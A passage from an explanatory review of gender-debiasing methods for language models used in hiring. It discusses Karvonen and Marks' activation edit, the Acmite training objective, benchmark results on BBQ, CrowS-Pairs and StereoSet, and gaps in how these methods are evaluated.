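| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changed interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but the edit must also have changed how Gemma-3 12B assesses applicants in some other way. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's level would raise the average interview rate by only 6 points, and this model's average rose by 13.5.

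The researchers didn't train a new probe on the edited vectors, the test that exposed the weakness of hard debiasing in 2019. Their formula suggests that a new probe would still find some gender information. Linear erasure requires the vectors for women and men to have the same average, but dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the line between the two averages. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. Then u points along (2, 1), and removing that component leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8). The remaining difference may not affect hiring decisions, since a model can represent gender without using it, but the evidence that the method works comes only from the tests, because the formula doesn't guarantee it.

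Karvonen and Marks tested proxies for race by adding membership of a college's alumni network to CVs without names. Models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this effect. They did not run a similar test for gender, although *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* argues that a CV's wording gives many clues to the applicant's gender even without a name.

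Audits with swapped names can't detect this problem, because both versions of the CV have the same wording. They also have no record of who would have been good at the job, so they can't measure a true-positive-rate gap, which De-Arteaga and colleagues could do because they had real biographies with known occupations.

The method also requires access to a model's internal vectors, so an employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude through the internet can't apply it.

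### Acmite and the older benchmarks

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, published in October, take a different approach and train a model to ignore stereotypes in its prompt. They collected 3,953 stereotypes and had another language model write a fair counterpart for each. For the claim that women lack technical competence, the counterpart says that competence depends on individual skills. Training compares the model's predictions in three situations: p₀ for a neutral task alone, pₛ with a stereotype added to the prompt, and p_f with the fair counterpart added instead. It minimises

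L(anchor) + λ₁ D(pₛ‖p₀) + λ₂ D(pₛ‖p_f)

averaged over the words of the answer. D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. If adding a stereotype raised the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8, D would be 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. The average of D(pₛ‖p₀) approximates the mutual information between the stereotype and the answer, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. The anchor term trains the model to give answers that another model has checked for gender assumptions.

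The anchor term matters more than the emphasis on mutual information suggests. If a model is so biased that it gives the same stereotyped answer in all three situations, both D terms are zero and only the anchor term can correct the bias.

These are the results for two small models. Zero is best for BBQ, 50 for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and 100 for fluency.

| Model | BBQ, no evidence | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Fluency |
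|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, original | −1.59 | 59.06 | 67.45 | 93.92 |
| Phi-4-mini, Acmite | −0.46 | 55.63 | 64.39 | 93.46 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 0.14 | 57.50 | 67.54 | 93.19 |
| Qwen3-4B, Acmite | 0.00 | 56.25 | 67.02 | 92.93 |

Phi-4-mini improved modestly and Qwen3-4B slightly. However, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.5% on BBQ questions that don't give enough evidence to answer them.

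Lan and colleagues follow several of the lessons from 2019 to 2022. They use more than one measure, report fluency beside the stereotype scores, and check that the model can still do mathematics and answer science questions. They warn against relying on a single benchmark, noting that Qwen3-4B looked almost unbiased on BBQ before training but not on the other two tests. Marcuzzi and colleagues likewise present each pair of options in both orders and use 54 variations of their prompts, so the result is less likely to depend on order or wording.

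Both teams still use StereoSet, years after the audit that found many of its items faulty, and Lan and colleagues also use CrowS-Pairs, which the same audit criticised. Neither team tests a complete hiring system.

The omission is serious for Acmite because its trained component switches on only when a prompt is similar enough to one of the collected stereotypes. A CV with Julia's name at the top and ten years of management experience may not resemble any of them, and the original model would then make the decision.
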